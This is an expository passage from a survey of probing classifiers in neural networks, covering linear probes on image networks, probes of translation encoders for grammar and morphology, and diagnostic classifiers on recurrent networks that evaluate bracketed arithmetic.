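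Alain and Bengio gave the example of a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of it, the file's bytes printed as hexadecimal digits. The hex dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but someone on the savannah could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. Similarly, a network's representation of an image becomes more convenient to use from layer to layer. For their purposes, they therefore proposed replacing the information-theoretic notion of information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier".

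Even in a very small network, a layer can lose information and still make a property easier to read. The property here is again whether two numbers, a and b, have the same sign, which a linear probe cannot determine from a and b themselves. One layer computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b).

| a, b | Signs | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | same | 2 | 0 | 2 |
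| −1, −1 | same | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | different | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | different | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on the layer's output gets all four cases right by adding the two values and answering "same" if the sum is above 1. But the layer's output is identical for the last two rows. If the four cases are equally likely, a and b together contain 2 bits, and the layer's output contains only 1.5. The inputs and the output each contain exactly one bit about whether the signs agree.

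A layer can also keep information in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use. Alain and Bengio generated examples of 128 random numbers each and labelled them by the sign of a weighted sum, so that a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly. They passed the examples through an untrained network with 32 layers of 128 units. Averaged over 100 such data sets, the probe's error was close to zero on the input and rose towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing, in the deeper layers.

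Hardly any information can have been lost, though. The network's non-linear function left positive numbers unchanged and halved negative ones, which is easy to undo, and a square matrix of random weights almost always has an inverse. Apart from rounding errors, one could therefore compute the exact input from the last layer. Alain and Bengio took the result as a partial explanation of why very deep networks are hard to train. The output layer starts from useless values, so the corrections that training sends back from it are useless too.

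Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, later built a network in which convenience grows with depth although no information is lost before the final classification step. Each block works on two halves of a layer's values, a and b. Leaving aside some rearrangement, the new halves are

a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b)

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and non-linear functions. Anyone who has a′ and b′ can recover b, which is a′, then compute F(b) and subtract it from b′ to get a. Nothing is lost, however complicated F is. The network misclassified 24.7% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, exactly as many as a standard 50-layer network. It needed about seven times as many weights to do so, and a version of roughly normal size got 26.7% wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the classes still became progressively easier to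 separate with depth. Many researchers had thought that image networks succeed by discarding irrelevant detail, and this result shows that they don't have to.

In 2020, other researchers used the data processing inequality to question what probes measure at all.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Alain and Bengio first tested probes on real data with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and they placed a probe before and after nearly every operation. After ten passes through the training data, each probe had a lower error than the one before it in the network, with one small exception.

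The scores before training are more surprising. A probe on the raw pixels got 8% of the digits wrong. After the pixels had gone through layers of random weights, the error was down to 2%, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Random layers had ruined the artificial data, but those data were perfectly separable to begin with and could only get worse. A linear probe can't quite separate the digits using raw pixels, so there was room for improvement. A non-linear layer gives the probe new quantities to weight, as in the example of the signs, and if there are enough of them, some will be useful by chance.

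To show that training made a digit's identity readable at some layer, one has to compare the probe's accuracy there with the accuracy at the same layer before training. An accuracy of 98% in the trained network is not enough by itself. Untrained sentence encoders later raised the same problem for probing in language.

Alain and Bengio also wanted to follow a large network, Inception v3, as it learned to classify ImageNet pictures. They trained it for two to three weeks and saved a copy every hour, then realised that they could not train about 20 probes for each copy, or some 7,000 to 10,000 in total. Even a single probe could be too large, because the largest layer they wanted to probe had 426,320 values. A probe on that layer for 1,000 classes would have needed 426 million weights, about sixteen times as many as a whole 50-layer network of the period.

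In a later version of the paper they got around this by giving each probe a random sample of 1,000 values from its layer. After two weeks of training, the error fell almost continuously from the first probe to the last. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that the sampling complicates the comparison, since a probe receives a quarter of the values in a layer of 4,000 but only about one in 400 from the largest layer. Layers near the output of such networks tend to be smaller, so the sampling probably exaggerated the benefit of depth. They pointed out that 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 values, which makes most of them roughly comparable.

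The final version, from November 2018, adds ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which each block adds its result to its own input. Alain and Bengio probed this network after it had been trained. They computed each layer's values once and stored them on disk, which let them read 6,000 examples a second instead of computing about 100. The probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. Random guessing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes gives an error of 0.999, so a linear classifier gets almost no information about the class from the raw pixels. The last probe's error is somewhat higher than the 0.247 that Jacobsen and colleagues list for a standard network of this depth. The gap may mean that the probes fell short of the best possible linear classifiers, which the theory assumes.

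### Half a network left idle

Alain and Bengio thought probes could also help find faults during training. They added a skip connection to another 128-layer network, which joined a copy of the input image to the values entering layer 64. They expected the second half of the network to train first, since it now had direct access to the image, and thought the network might use the first half later.

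With the shortcut, the network became trainable, and its error fell without any sign of a problem. But the probes showed that half of the network was idle. Even after long training, they detected no useful signal passing through layers 1 to 63, although the weights there were not zero.

The diagnosis is plausible but not certain, because the upper layers are non-linear and might use information in layer 63 that a linear probe misses.

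### Probing for the network's own classes

In the final version of their paper, Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability "increases monotonically as we go to deeper layers". They described this as an indirect consequence of the demand that training places on the last layer. That demand explains why the last layer does well, but not why the improvement is gradual, since most of it could in principle happen just before the output. They found the regularity interesting enough to call for a deeper investigation.

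Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) had already found this trend, and found that it was not always smooth, in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*. They computed how similar each layer made every pair of pictures, extracted the main directions of variation from these similarities, and fitted a linear model to the first few directions. They judged a layer better if the model needed fewer directions to reach a given accuracy. On 10,000 handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs, later layers generally allowed models that were both simpler and more accurate. On the photographs, however, a network without convolutions did not separate the classes until its last layer, while a convolutional network separated them gradually over more layers.

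All of these curves show how well probes predict the classes that the network was trained to output. The sentence probes of the same year tested properties such as length and word order, which the encoders were never trained to output. When a probe predicts the network's own classes, a high score at the last layer is expected, so only the change in score across the earlier layers is informative. Training does not directly require the last layer to encode any other property, so the score for such a property can rise, stay flat or fall with depth.

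Montavon and colleagues had also trained networks only to tell whether a picture was upside down, then measured how well each layer predicted the digit or object in it. The first layers of the convolutional network predicted this better than the input did, but the layers of the network without convolutions did not.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, compared the two kinds of probing in deeper networks. In a 19-layer network trained on ten classes of small photographs, a linear probe for those classes came within 5% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The remaining layers, which they called the tunnel, added little. When they probed the same networks for ten classes from another collection, accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then dropped. Within the tunnel, the layers' vectors varied in fewer independent directions, eventually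 about ten, the number of training classes. Ten directions are enough to tell those classes apart but can preserve few other distinctions.

The length of the tunnel depends on the task. A 34-layer network needed 20 layers to come within 5% of its final accuracy on ten classes, and 29 layers on a hundred. This may explain why *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports an almost linear rise in probe accuracy through a 152-layer network for 300 classes, similar to what Alain and Bengio found. When the probe only had to distinguish animals from objects, its accuracy levelled off around layer 124.

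Training a network on the probed task can produce the steady rise in accuracy. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed a general-purpose image network on pictures very different from its training images, and probes on the middle layers were the most accurate. After they trained the network further on the probed task, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers.

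The same study applied linear probes to nine language models of 1 to 12 billion weights, in more than 54,000 evaluations. These models are transformers, stacks of layers that compute a vector for every word or piece of a word. Odonnat and colleagues wanted to find the vectors that work best as input to a classifier. They averaged the vectors of each text at a given layer and trained a linear probe on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. For all nine models, the best layer was roughly 50 to 70% of the way through. Vectors from a normalisation step inside the layer at 60% depth gave an average accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than the output of the last layer. With the ordinary output of the layer at 60% depth, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.3, so the choice of step mattered as well as the depth.

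## Testing translation encoders for grammar, 2016 to 2017

Alain and Bengio probed image networks for the classes those networks had been trained to output. A translation system, by contrast, learns only from pairs of sentences, without labels for subjects or verb tense. If a probe can predict such grammatical features from the system's encoder, the encoder may have learned them because they help with translation.

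There is good reason to think that knowing grammar would help a system translate. German often puts the verb in a different place from English, and its articles and adjectives take endings that depend on the noun. For more than a decade, researchers had built translation systems around parse trees, which show how the words of a sentence group into phrases. But by 2016, neural systems without parse trees had overtaken them in translation competitions, as Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*. Either the neural systems had learned some syntax on their own, or translation needed less of it than people had thought.

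Researchers can also compare a translation network with a second network of the same design trained to copy English sentences. A large difference between the two encoders probably comes from the task, since the design and the English input are the same.

### Voice, tense and whole parse trees

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) trained recurrent encoder-decoders to translate English into French and German and, for comparison, another to copy English. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes (logistic regressions) on the encoder states.

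Three of their labels describe a whole sentence: its voice (active or passive), the tense of its main verb, and its top-level constituents, which are the phrases directly below the root of the parse tree. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared" consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The probe classified each sentence as one of the 19 most common sequences of constituents or put it in a twentieth class for all the others. Two more labels give a single word's part of speech and the smallest phrase that contains it.

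Shi and colleagues trained the voice probe on 9,000 sentences and tested it on 1,000. Always answering "active" would have been right 82.8% of the time. The probe reached 92.8% accuracy on the English–French encoder but only 82.7% on the copying encoder.

The copying encoder's vectors must have contained the information about voice, because a vector from which a decoder can reproduce "the cat was chased by the dog" contains enough to determine that the sentence is passive. The result therefore shows a difference in convenience, in the sense of Alain and Bengio. Training on translation, unlike training on copying, put voice into a form that a linear probe could read from a few thousand examples.

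Shi and colleagues also tested how much of a sentence's full structure each encoder preserves, which a probe that outputs one label per sentence cannot show. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a new decoder to write the whole parse tree as a string of labels and brackets. For "the dog barked", the string would mark "the dog" as a noun phrase, "barked" as a verb phrase, and the two together as a sentence.

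Shi and colleagues concluded that the translation encoders had learned both local and global syntax. Voice, tense, parts of speech and the sentence's broad structure could all be recovered from the encoders to some degree, but finer details of the syntax trees were missing. Lower layers were better for word-level labels such as part of speech, and higher layers for more global ones.

The decoder that writes out parse trees is a much more powerful probe than a logistic regression. It is itself a recurrent network and can learn from its training trees what English parse trees usually look like, so it may fill in structure that the encoder's vector does not specify. A correct tree is therefore weaker evidence about the encoder than it would be if a simple probe had produced it, and the comparison with other encoders matters more than the absolute score.

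### Verbs and sentence lengths as shortcuts

Conneau and colleagues, who reused the tense and top-level constituent tasks in their 2018 benchmark, found it unclear whether Shi and colleagues had kept the same verb forms out of both training and test data. If they had not, the probe could have memorized which verbs went with "past". Conneau and colleagues raised the same doubt about sentence length. In their own tense data, a linear classifier given only the number of words got 56.5% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so length helped only slightly in those data.

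The copying model partly addresses this objection. Its probe used the same sentences and could equally have exploited repeated words or length, yet it did no better than the baseline on voice. However, the identity of a word may be easier to read from a translation encoder than from a copying one, in which case a probe could memorise words successfully on the first encoder and fail on the second.

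### Word endings in Arabic, German, French and Czech

English has few word endings, so it is a limited test of whether an encoder learns morphology, the internal structure of words. The form of the German verb "empfängt" ("receives") indicates third person, singular, present tense and indicative mood. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed encoders for Arabic, German, French and Czech. The labels were parts of speech and full morphological tags, which combine features such as case, number, gender and tense.

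Their systems used attention, so for each output word the decoder computed a new weighted average of the encoder's states instead of relying on a single vector for the whole sentence. Each input word had its own state, and the probe predicted the word's tag from that state alone. The encoders were two-layer LSTMs with 500 numbers per state, trained on transcripts of TED talks. The probe had one hidden layer of 500 units.

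Belinkov and colleagues compared networks that look up one vector per word with networks that compute a word's vector from its characters. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy with word-based input, then with character-based input. All the systems translated into English.

| Language and task | Word vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, part of speech | 91.1 / 92.0 | 93.6 / 95.2 | 93.5 / 94.6 |
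| French, part of speech | 92.1 / 92.9 | 95.1 / 95.9 | 94.6 / 95.6 |
| Czech, part of speech | 76.3 / 78.3 | 77.0 / 79.1 | 75.7 / 80.6 |
| German, full tag | 87.6 / 88.8 | 89.5 / 91.2 | 88.7 / 90.5 |

Character-based input gave higher accuracy in every comparison. The gain was larger for Arabic, where part-of-speech accuracy rose from 89.6% to 95.4%. Belinkov and colleagues found that character-based input helped especially with rare and unseen words, probably because a network given letters can recognise a familiar ending on a new word.

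They also reported that layer 1 consistently beat layer 2, and suggested that lower layers specialise in word structure and higher ones in meaning. The results in the table are less consistent than they reported. With character-based input, layer 2 was better for Czech by 1.5 points, and with word-based input the two layers differed by only 0.1 points on German parts of speech.

Belinkov and colleagues found that Arabic encoders gave the best Arabic tags when trained to translate into English, followed by German and then Hebrew. This was unexpected because Hebrew has similar morphology to Arabic, so translating into it might be expected to force the encoder to learn more about Arabic word forms than translating into English would. The difference was smaller for German encoders, which scored 93.5% on part of speech when the target was English and 92.7% when it was Arabic.

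Belinkov and colleagues suggested that the systems translating into English were simply better, but output quality cannot be the whole explanation. Networks that copied their input did so almost perfectly and still produced worse vectors for tagging; the German one scored 89.3%. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues had found for voice, using a different probe and different languages.

### A decoder state and the word it belongs to

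The same paper compared the encoder with the decoder, and the result changed between versions. The version in the conference proceedings reported 89.6% for part-of-speech tagging with Arabic encoder states and 43.9% with Arabic decoder states. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the decoder's representations held little information about morphology. In the revised version of *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, the decoder figure is 86.7%, and they conclude that the encoder and decoder differ little.

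The old figure of 43.9% reappears in the revised paper as the accuracy of predicting the tag of the next word. At each step, the decoder takes in the word it has just produced and computes a state that it uses to choose the next word. That state can be paired with either word, and the first analysis had evidently paired it with the next one. The probe's accuracy could not reveal the problem, because 43.9% was well above the majority baseline of 20% and looked like an ordinary weak result.

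It is still odd that the next word's tag was so hard to predict, since the state is used to predict the next word. Belinkov and colleagues thought this was because the softmax layer after it did most of the predicting. But that layer is only a linear classifier, so it is not obvious why a multilayer probe could not learn part of the same prediction.

Removing attention lowered the encoder's accuracy from 89.6% to 74.1%, but the decoder's only from 86.7% to 85.5%. This is probably because the decoder then receives only the encoder's final state. The encoder's earlier states have to pass information on to later ones, but they don't have to represent their own words in a form a classifier can read.

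### Meaning, context and a stricter baseline

The layer comparison seemed to show that lower layers encode information about words and higher layers encode information about sentences. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) tested this with labels that belong to single words but depend on meaning. For example, "herself" is reflexive in "Sarah bought herself a book" but adds emphasis in "Sarah herself bought a book". Both uses have the same part of speech but different semantic tags, and their Spanish translations are "se" and "misma" respectively.

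They trained four-layer encoders on two million English sentences from United Nations documents, with Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese as the target language. These accuracies are percentages averaged over the five target languages. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

| Task and encoder | Baseline | Word vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
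|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, left to right | 92.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Semantic tag, left to right | 82.0 | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Part of speech, both directions | 92.0 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Semantic tag, both directions | 82.0 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

The baseline column weakens some of the earlier evidence. Shi and colleagues and the first morphology paper had compared their part-of-speech scores with a global majority baseline, which gives every word the same tag. That baseline is very easy to beat, because most English words are nearly always used as a single part of speech. Against the per-word baseline, the left-to-right encoders showed no advantage on part of speech. They beat it by about six points on semantic tags, so their states clearly contained information that depends on context.

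Semantic tags label single words, yet a probe predicted them slightly better from layer 4 than from layer 1, which revised earlier conclusions about the layers. The improvement was largest for discourse relations, which depend on the surrounding sentence. For example, "and" can join two words or two clauses. Layer 1 did better on words for necessity, possibility and negation, perhaps because they form a short list ("must", "may", "not") that a probe can memorise.

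Belinkov and colleagues looked at the first three cases in which layer 1 matched the annotation by tagging "and" as joining short expressions, but layer 4 did not. In two of them, "and" joined clauses or sentences, so the annotation was wrong and layer 4's prediction was defensible. Errors in the labels may therefore hide a little of the higher layer's advantage.

Even so, layers beyond the first had little effect. Scores on semantic tags rose six points from the word vector to layer 1, but only 0.4 from layer 1 to layer 4. By comparison, letting the encoder read the sentence in both directions added about 3.5 points at the first layer. The gain from layer 1 to layer 4 was statistically significant for every target language except Chinese, but with more than 265,000 test words, even tiny differences are significant. As with the larger LSTMs of Adi and colleagues, the significance test does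 not measure how much retraining the network would change the scores.

The target-language effect shrank too. With two million training sentences, accuracies for the different target languages were usually within half a point of each other, though Chinese was somewhat lower. When Belinkov and colleagues cut the training data to 200,000 sentences, differences of one to two points returned. The apparent influence of the target language's grammar may therefore have been largely a result of small training sets.

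In their longer 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues added syntactic relations. The probe, now linear, received the states of two words linked in the annotation and predicted the relation between them, such as subject or object. Its accuracy for English was 93.4%, compared with 67.1% for a baseline that assigned each pair of words its most common relation. The task is easier than parsing because the probe doesn't have to identify which words are linked.

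The fourth layer was the best single layer for these relations in most of the languages, and the first remained the best for morphology. Combining all the layers beat any one of them on both tasks, so no single layer contains all the useful information. When the probe used all the layers of encoders that took character-based input and read in both directions, it also beat the per-word baseline on English part of speech, 95.8% to 90.1%.

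Translation training also affected relation scores. They rose with depth for translation encoders, rose less for a copying encoder, and fell after the first layer for untrained encoders with random weights.

### Random labels on words

Conneau and colleagues had only raised the possibility that repeated words inflated the scores of Shi and colleagues. Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, measured how large such an effect can be. They randomly assigned each word in a French vocabulary to one of two classes, then trained probes to predict the class from the word vectors of translation systems. A linear probe reached 86% on test sentences and a multilayer probe 98%. Every occurrence of a word has the same vector at this level, so the probes had already seen most of the test vectors in training.

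Bisazza and Tump therefore split the vocabulary into two halves of 15,000 words, one for training the probe and one for testing it. They probed separately for tense, number and gender, and left out words whose form is ambiguous. With this split, probes on the word vectors did no better than the majority baseline on any of the three, but probes on the top recurrent layer still did clearly better. This may be because recurrent states can include information from context. In the French sentence "Les arbres sont hauts" ("The trees are high"), for example, the state at "arbres" can include information from "les", which shows that the noun is plural.

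This makes the earlier word-level scores hard to take at face value, especially those for word vectors. But it strengthens the case for the recurrent layers, which passed a test in which repeated words gave no advantage.

Bisazza and Tump also disputed the claim that encoders learn morphology better when the target language is easier. The target language made a large difference only for gender. French gender was easiest to detect when the system translated into Italian, where nouns often have the same gender as in French. It was harder to detect with German, whose genders are mostly unrelated to the French ones, and hardest with English, which hardly marks gender, even though the English system had the highest translation score of the three.

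To separate the effect of gender marking from the general similarity of French and Italian, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian data with its masculine form and trained a new system. It translated slightly better than the original (33.2 BLEU against 32.6), but French gender was much harder to read from its encoder. They called the encoder "lazy" because it seemed to learn a grammatical feature mainly when it could transfer the feature directly to the output. The experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing languages because it changed one property of the target and kept the source sentences the same.

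### The same English syntax for five target languages

Since gender depends so heavily on the target language, syntax might too. In *Encodings of Source Syntax*, Chang and Rafferty (2020) trained encoders on about 11 million English sentences, using the same five target languages as the semantic-tag study, plus an encoder that copied its input. A probe used the encoder's state after each word to predict that word's part of speech and the labels of the three levels above it in the parse tree. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" is a noun inside a noun phrase, which is inside a sentence. They trained 20 probes for each combination of encoder and task to avoid being misled by chance differences between probes.

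All five translation encoders beat the per-word baseline on the three higher levels, but the copying encoder did not consistently do so. On part of speech, every encoder scored slightly below the baseline, as in the semantic-tag study. Scores for the five target languages differed by less than two percentage points on each of the three higher levels. The encoders also did well and badly on the same labels, with scores across labels correlating at 0.98 or more. The systems' translation scores, meanwhile, ranged from 25 to 56 BLEU, although such scores are not strictly comparable across languages.

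Chang and Rafferty then read the 50 sentences with the highest accuracy at the third level up and the 50 with the lowest. Sixteen of the worst sentences either omitted a form of "to be", as in "He pronounced the homework finished", or described someone with a second noun phrase and no "who is", as in "Grant, the star baker". None of the best 50 contained either construction. The best sentences included six embedded clauses without "that", as in "The dog wished he was taller", but five of these followed verbs that usually introduce a clause, so the verb could serve as a cue. Infinitives, which are marked by "to", appeared 26 times in the best sentences and five times in the worst. Chang and Rafferty concluded that the encoders rely on explicit cues to find syntax.

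Sentence length complicates this reading, since the best sentences averaged 9 words and the worst 22, and longer sentences can contain more difficult constructions of every kind. The encoders also processed sentences only from left to right, so a state could not reflect cues later in the sentence.

Results from a conventional parser give some support to the explanation from cues. Chang and Rafferty trained a parser with a probabilistic grammar on the same partial sentences that the probes worked with. Its overall accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than the recurrent networks', but 9 points higher on the 50 sentences hardest for the translation encoders. Those sentences evidently contained usable evidence about their structure that the probes had not recovered from the encoders' states.

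## Diagnostic classifiers on recurrent networks, 2016 to 2018

The probes on translation encoders predicted labels for words and sentences, such as part of speech or tense. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, used probes to study what procedure a recurrent network follows as it processes its input step by step. They guessed a procedure, worked out the value it would reach after each word, and trained a probe to predict those values from the network's successive states. They called such a probe a diagnostic classifier. Hupkes and colleagues expanded the study in a 2017 preprint, which became a journal article in April 2018.

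### Arithmetic as a language

Veldhoen and colleagues used an artificial language in which every sentence has exactly one meaning. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets. Each sentence is an arithmetic expression with a pair of brackets around every operation, and its meaning is its value. For example, "(ten minus (five plus three))" means 2. An expression with nine numbers has eight operators and sixteen brackets, so the network reads 33 words.

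Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs and 20 simple recurrent networks to compute these values. Each network had word vectors of two numbers and a state of 15 numbers. The brackets were its only information about an expression's structure. After the last word, a linear output layer computed the answer as a weighted sum of the 15 state numbers plus a constant. Training reduced the squared difference between this answer and the correct one.

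The training set contained 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. The test set covered every length from one to nine, so three, six, eight and nine were new to the networks. Most GRUs handled them well. Hupkes (2020) noted in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that their errors grew slowly with length and did not jump at the lengths missing from training. The simple recurrent networks did much worse, and three of them failed even on expressions with three numbers.

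Hupkes and colleagues also studied a network they could analyze without a probe. Its design made it evaluate the innermost brackets first and work outwards, so they already knew its procedure, and they could plot its vectors because each had only two numbers. The word vectors for −10 to 10 looked disorganized, but after multiplication by the network's weights for the left and right sides of an operation, they were in order along two nearly perpendicular directions. The operator then moved the result close to one axis for "plus" and the other for "minus".

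Hupkes and colleagues plotted the states of the best GRU and found that two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the sign that applied to the next number changed. The output layer gave one of these units a negative weight and hardly used the other, although both could still affect later states. They could not tell from the plot whether the network computed the sign, so they turned to probes.

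### Two procedures with the same answer

Hupkes and colleagues compared two procedures. The *recursive* strategy evaluates each bracketed part separately. At an opening bracket it stores the current value and sign and restarts from zero, and at the closing bracket it combines the new value with the stored one. The *cumulative* strategy, which Veldhoen and colleagues had called "incremental", keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It must therefore track the sign that applies to the next number, a variable that Hupkes and colleagues called the *mode*.

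For the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies go through these values:

| Word just read | Recursive: value in the current brackets | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
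| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

After "3", the recursive strategy has computed 2 − 3 = −1 and still stores the 5 and its minus sign. The cumulative strategy has reached 6. It subtracted the 2 from the 5, because the 2 is inside brackets that follow a minus. It then added the 3, because the minus in front of the 3 reverses the earlier one. When the inner brackets close, the mode returns to minus, so it subtracts the 7.

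Both strategies end at −1, so the network's answers can't show which one it follows. The strategies differ in what the network has to store. Both require a record of earlier signs. In (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), for instance, the 2 adds to the total, while in (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)) it reduces the total, because the operator after the 8 is different. The recursive strategy also requires the network to store the values of all the unfinished brackets.

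### From a strategy to a series of targets

Each of the three columns of values in the table can serve as a series of targets for a probe. Let **h**ₜ be the GRU's state after word t and rₜ the running total at that point. The probe computes

**a**·**h**ₜ + c

using the same weights **a** and constant c after every word, and training adjusts them to bring the result close to rₜ across many expressions. A separate probe learns the values of the recursive strategy in the same way. Since the targets are numbers, these two probes are linear regressions rather than classifiers. The probe for the mode is a classifier with two answers.

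Like Alain and Bengio, Hupkes and colleagues kept their probes linear so that the probes would not do much computation themselves. Hupkes later argued that comparing two hypotheses on the same states with the same kind of probe was a further safeguard, because a single probe's accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. A probe that computes part of the answer itself can do so for either hypothesis, so the comparison is fairer than a single score, although one series of targets may still be easier for a linear probe than the other.

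On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions of the probe for the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the targets, compared with 0.52 for the recursive strategy. Squaring the correlations shows that the predictions account for about 90% and 27% of the variation in the targets. Accuracy on the mode was between 0.98 and 1.0 for expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 for nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy and that a fully recursive one is unlikely.

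The correlation of 0.52 does not necessarily mean that the network uses any recursion. In an expression such as (((3 − 1) − 5) − 4), where all the brackets open at the start, the two strategies go through the same values. Many randomly built expressions contain stretches like this, so the recursive probe could partly succeed even on a network that stored only a running total.

The probe's predictions also matched the running total imperfectly. The total in the table stays the same at brackets and operators and jumps at numbers, while the predictions changed a little at every word. Hupkes and colleagues thought a strategy that takes in each number gradually would describe the network better. This mismatch does not lower a correlation much, because correlation mainly depends on whether two series rise and fall together.

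### The trouble with right-branching expressions

The probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions, in which all the brackets open at the start, but badly on right-branching ones such as (3 − (1 − (5 − 4))), in which all the brackets close at the end.

The two versions of the study give opposite interpretations of this result. Veldhoen and colleagues considered it consistent with the cumulative strategy, reasoning that a network can process left-branching expressions locally and would have trouble with a large store of earlier signs. Hupkes and colleagues considered it inconsistent, because their written procedure saves the mode at every opening bracket and restores it at every closing one. In a right-branching expression, no bracket closes until the last number has been read, so the saved modes never affect the total. Processing left-branching expressions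 requires them constantly, so those expressions should have been harder.

The signs of the numbers may explain why the network found the opposite. In the left-branching (((3 − 1) − 5) − 4), each number's sign is the operator in front of it, which gives 3 − 1 − 5 − 4. In the right-branching (3 − (1 − (5 − 4))), each new minus reverses the previous sign, which gives 3 − 1 + 5 − 4. A network that applies the latest operator to the next number is therefore always right on left-branching expressions but often wrong on right-branching ones.

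Hupkes proposed a revised procedure in the 2020 dissertation. It saves a sign only when a minus comes directly before an opening bracket, so it needs almost no storage for left-branching expressions. If the network works this way, its state should encode whether the current word is inside brackets that follow a minus, and how many brackets must close before that stops being true. Linear probes predicted both very accurately. The revision came after the misfit, so the misfit is not evidence for it, but the new probes tested predictions that could have failed.

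Some of the misfit may simply come from the GRU's own errors. Its answers were much worse on right-branching expressions, and the probes' targets were the correct running totals. If the network follows the cumulative strategy but makes mistakes, its states will contain incorrect totals, and a probe that reads them perfectly will still score badly.

A further experiment in the dissertation shows how hard it is to locate information from a probe's weights. The probe that detected the scope of a minus gave large weights to several units, which suggested that the information was spread out. Hupkes then tested each unit alone by setting all the other weights to zero. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit was enough for almost perfect accuracy.

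### A linear probe for a linear output layer

Hupkes and colleagues had another reason for using linear probes. The network's output layer is linear, so they thought it reasonable to assume that a linear probe could also read the information the network computes. If **h** is the state after the last word, the network's answer is

**v**·**h** + k

where **v** and k are the weights and constant of the output layer. This has the same form as the probe. A network that computes the right answer therefore comes with a linear probe that reads the answer from its last state.

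The argument strictly covers only the last state, because training never applies the output layer to an earlier one. In this language, the first part of an expression is never a complete expression on its own, so the networks never had to output a running total partway through. The fact that a linear probe could decode the running total from earlier states is therefore informative.

A linear probe is more likely to miss a recursive strategy than a cumulative one. A network that keeps a running total can store it from the start in the form that the output layer will need. A network that follows the recursive strategy has to store unfinished values, which it uses only to compute later states, through gates and non-linear functions, so it could store them in a form that no linear probe can read. The low correlation of 0.52 is therefore weaker evidence against recursion than the high correlation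 of 0.95 is for a readable running total.

A linear probe can also add values that the network stores separately. Suppose that after "3" in the worked example, one part of the network's state holds the 5 and another holds the signed contribution of the inner brackets, which is +1 because subtracting −1 adds 1. A linear probe can add the two and report 6, although the network itself has not combined them. The recursive probe would fail to recover −1, because turning +1 into −1 in some expressions and not in others requires multiplying by a sign, which a linear probe cannot do. This network would give high scores for the cumulative strategy and low ones for the recursive strategy while keeping the results of separate brackets apart. A probe for the signed contribution of the current brackets could help test this possibility.

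The mode indicates which sign the network should give the next number. It is always plus after the final bracket, so the output layer doesn't need it to produce the answer. The linear output layer therefore can't explain why a linear probe reads the mode so accurately in the middle of an expression. Together, the results are good evidence that the GRU gives each number its final sign as it arrives, but weaker evidence that the GRU immediately adds that number to a running total.

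Hupkes and colleagues considered probing the GRU's gates, where a linear probe might miss information because the gates' values affect the state only after a multiplication and a non-linear function. But they warned that a more complex probe might infer "features that are not actually used by the network" from traces of the word vectors in the larger state. A linear probe carries the same risk to a smaller degree, and the arithmetic study did not test whether changing the states changed the answers.

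### Singular and plural in a language model

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, made such a change in a network trained on ordinary text. The network was an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units each, which predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Gulordava and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia and released it.

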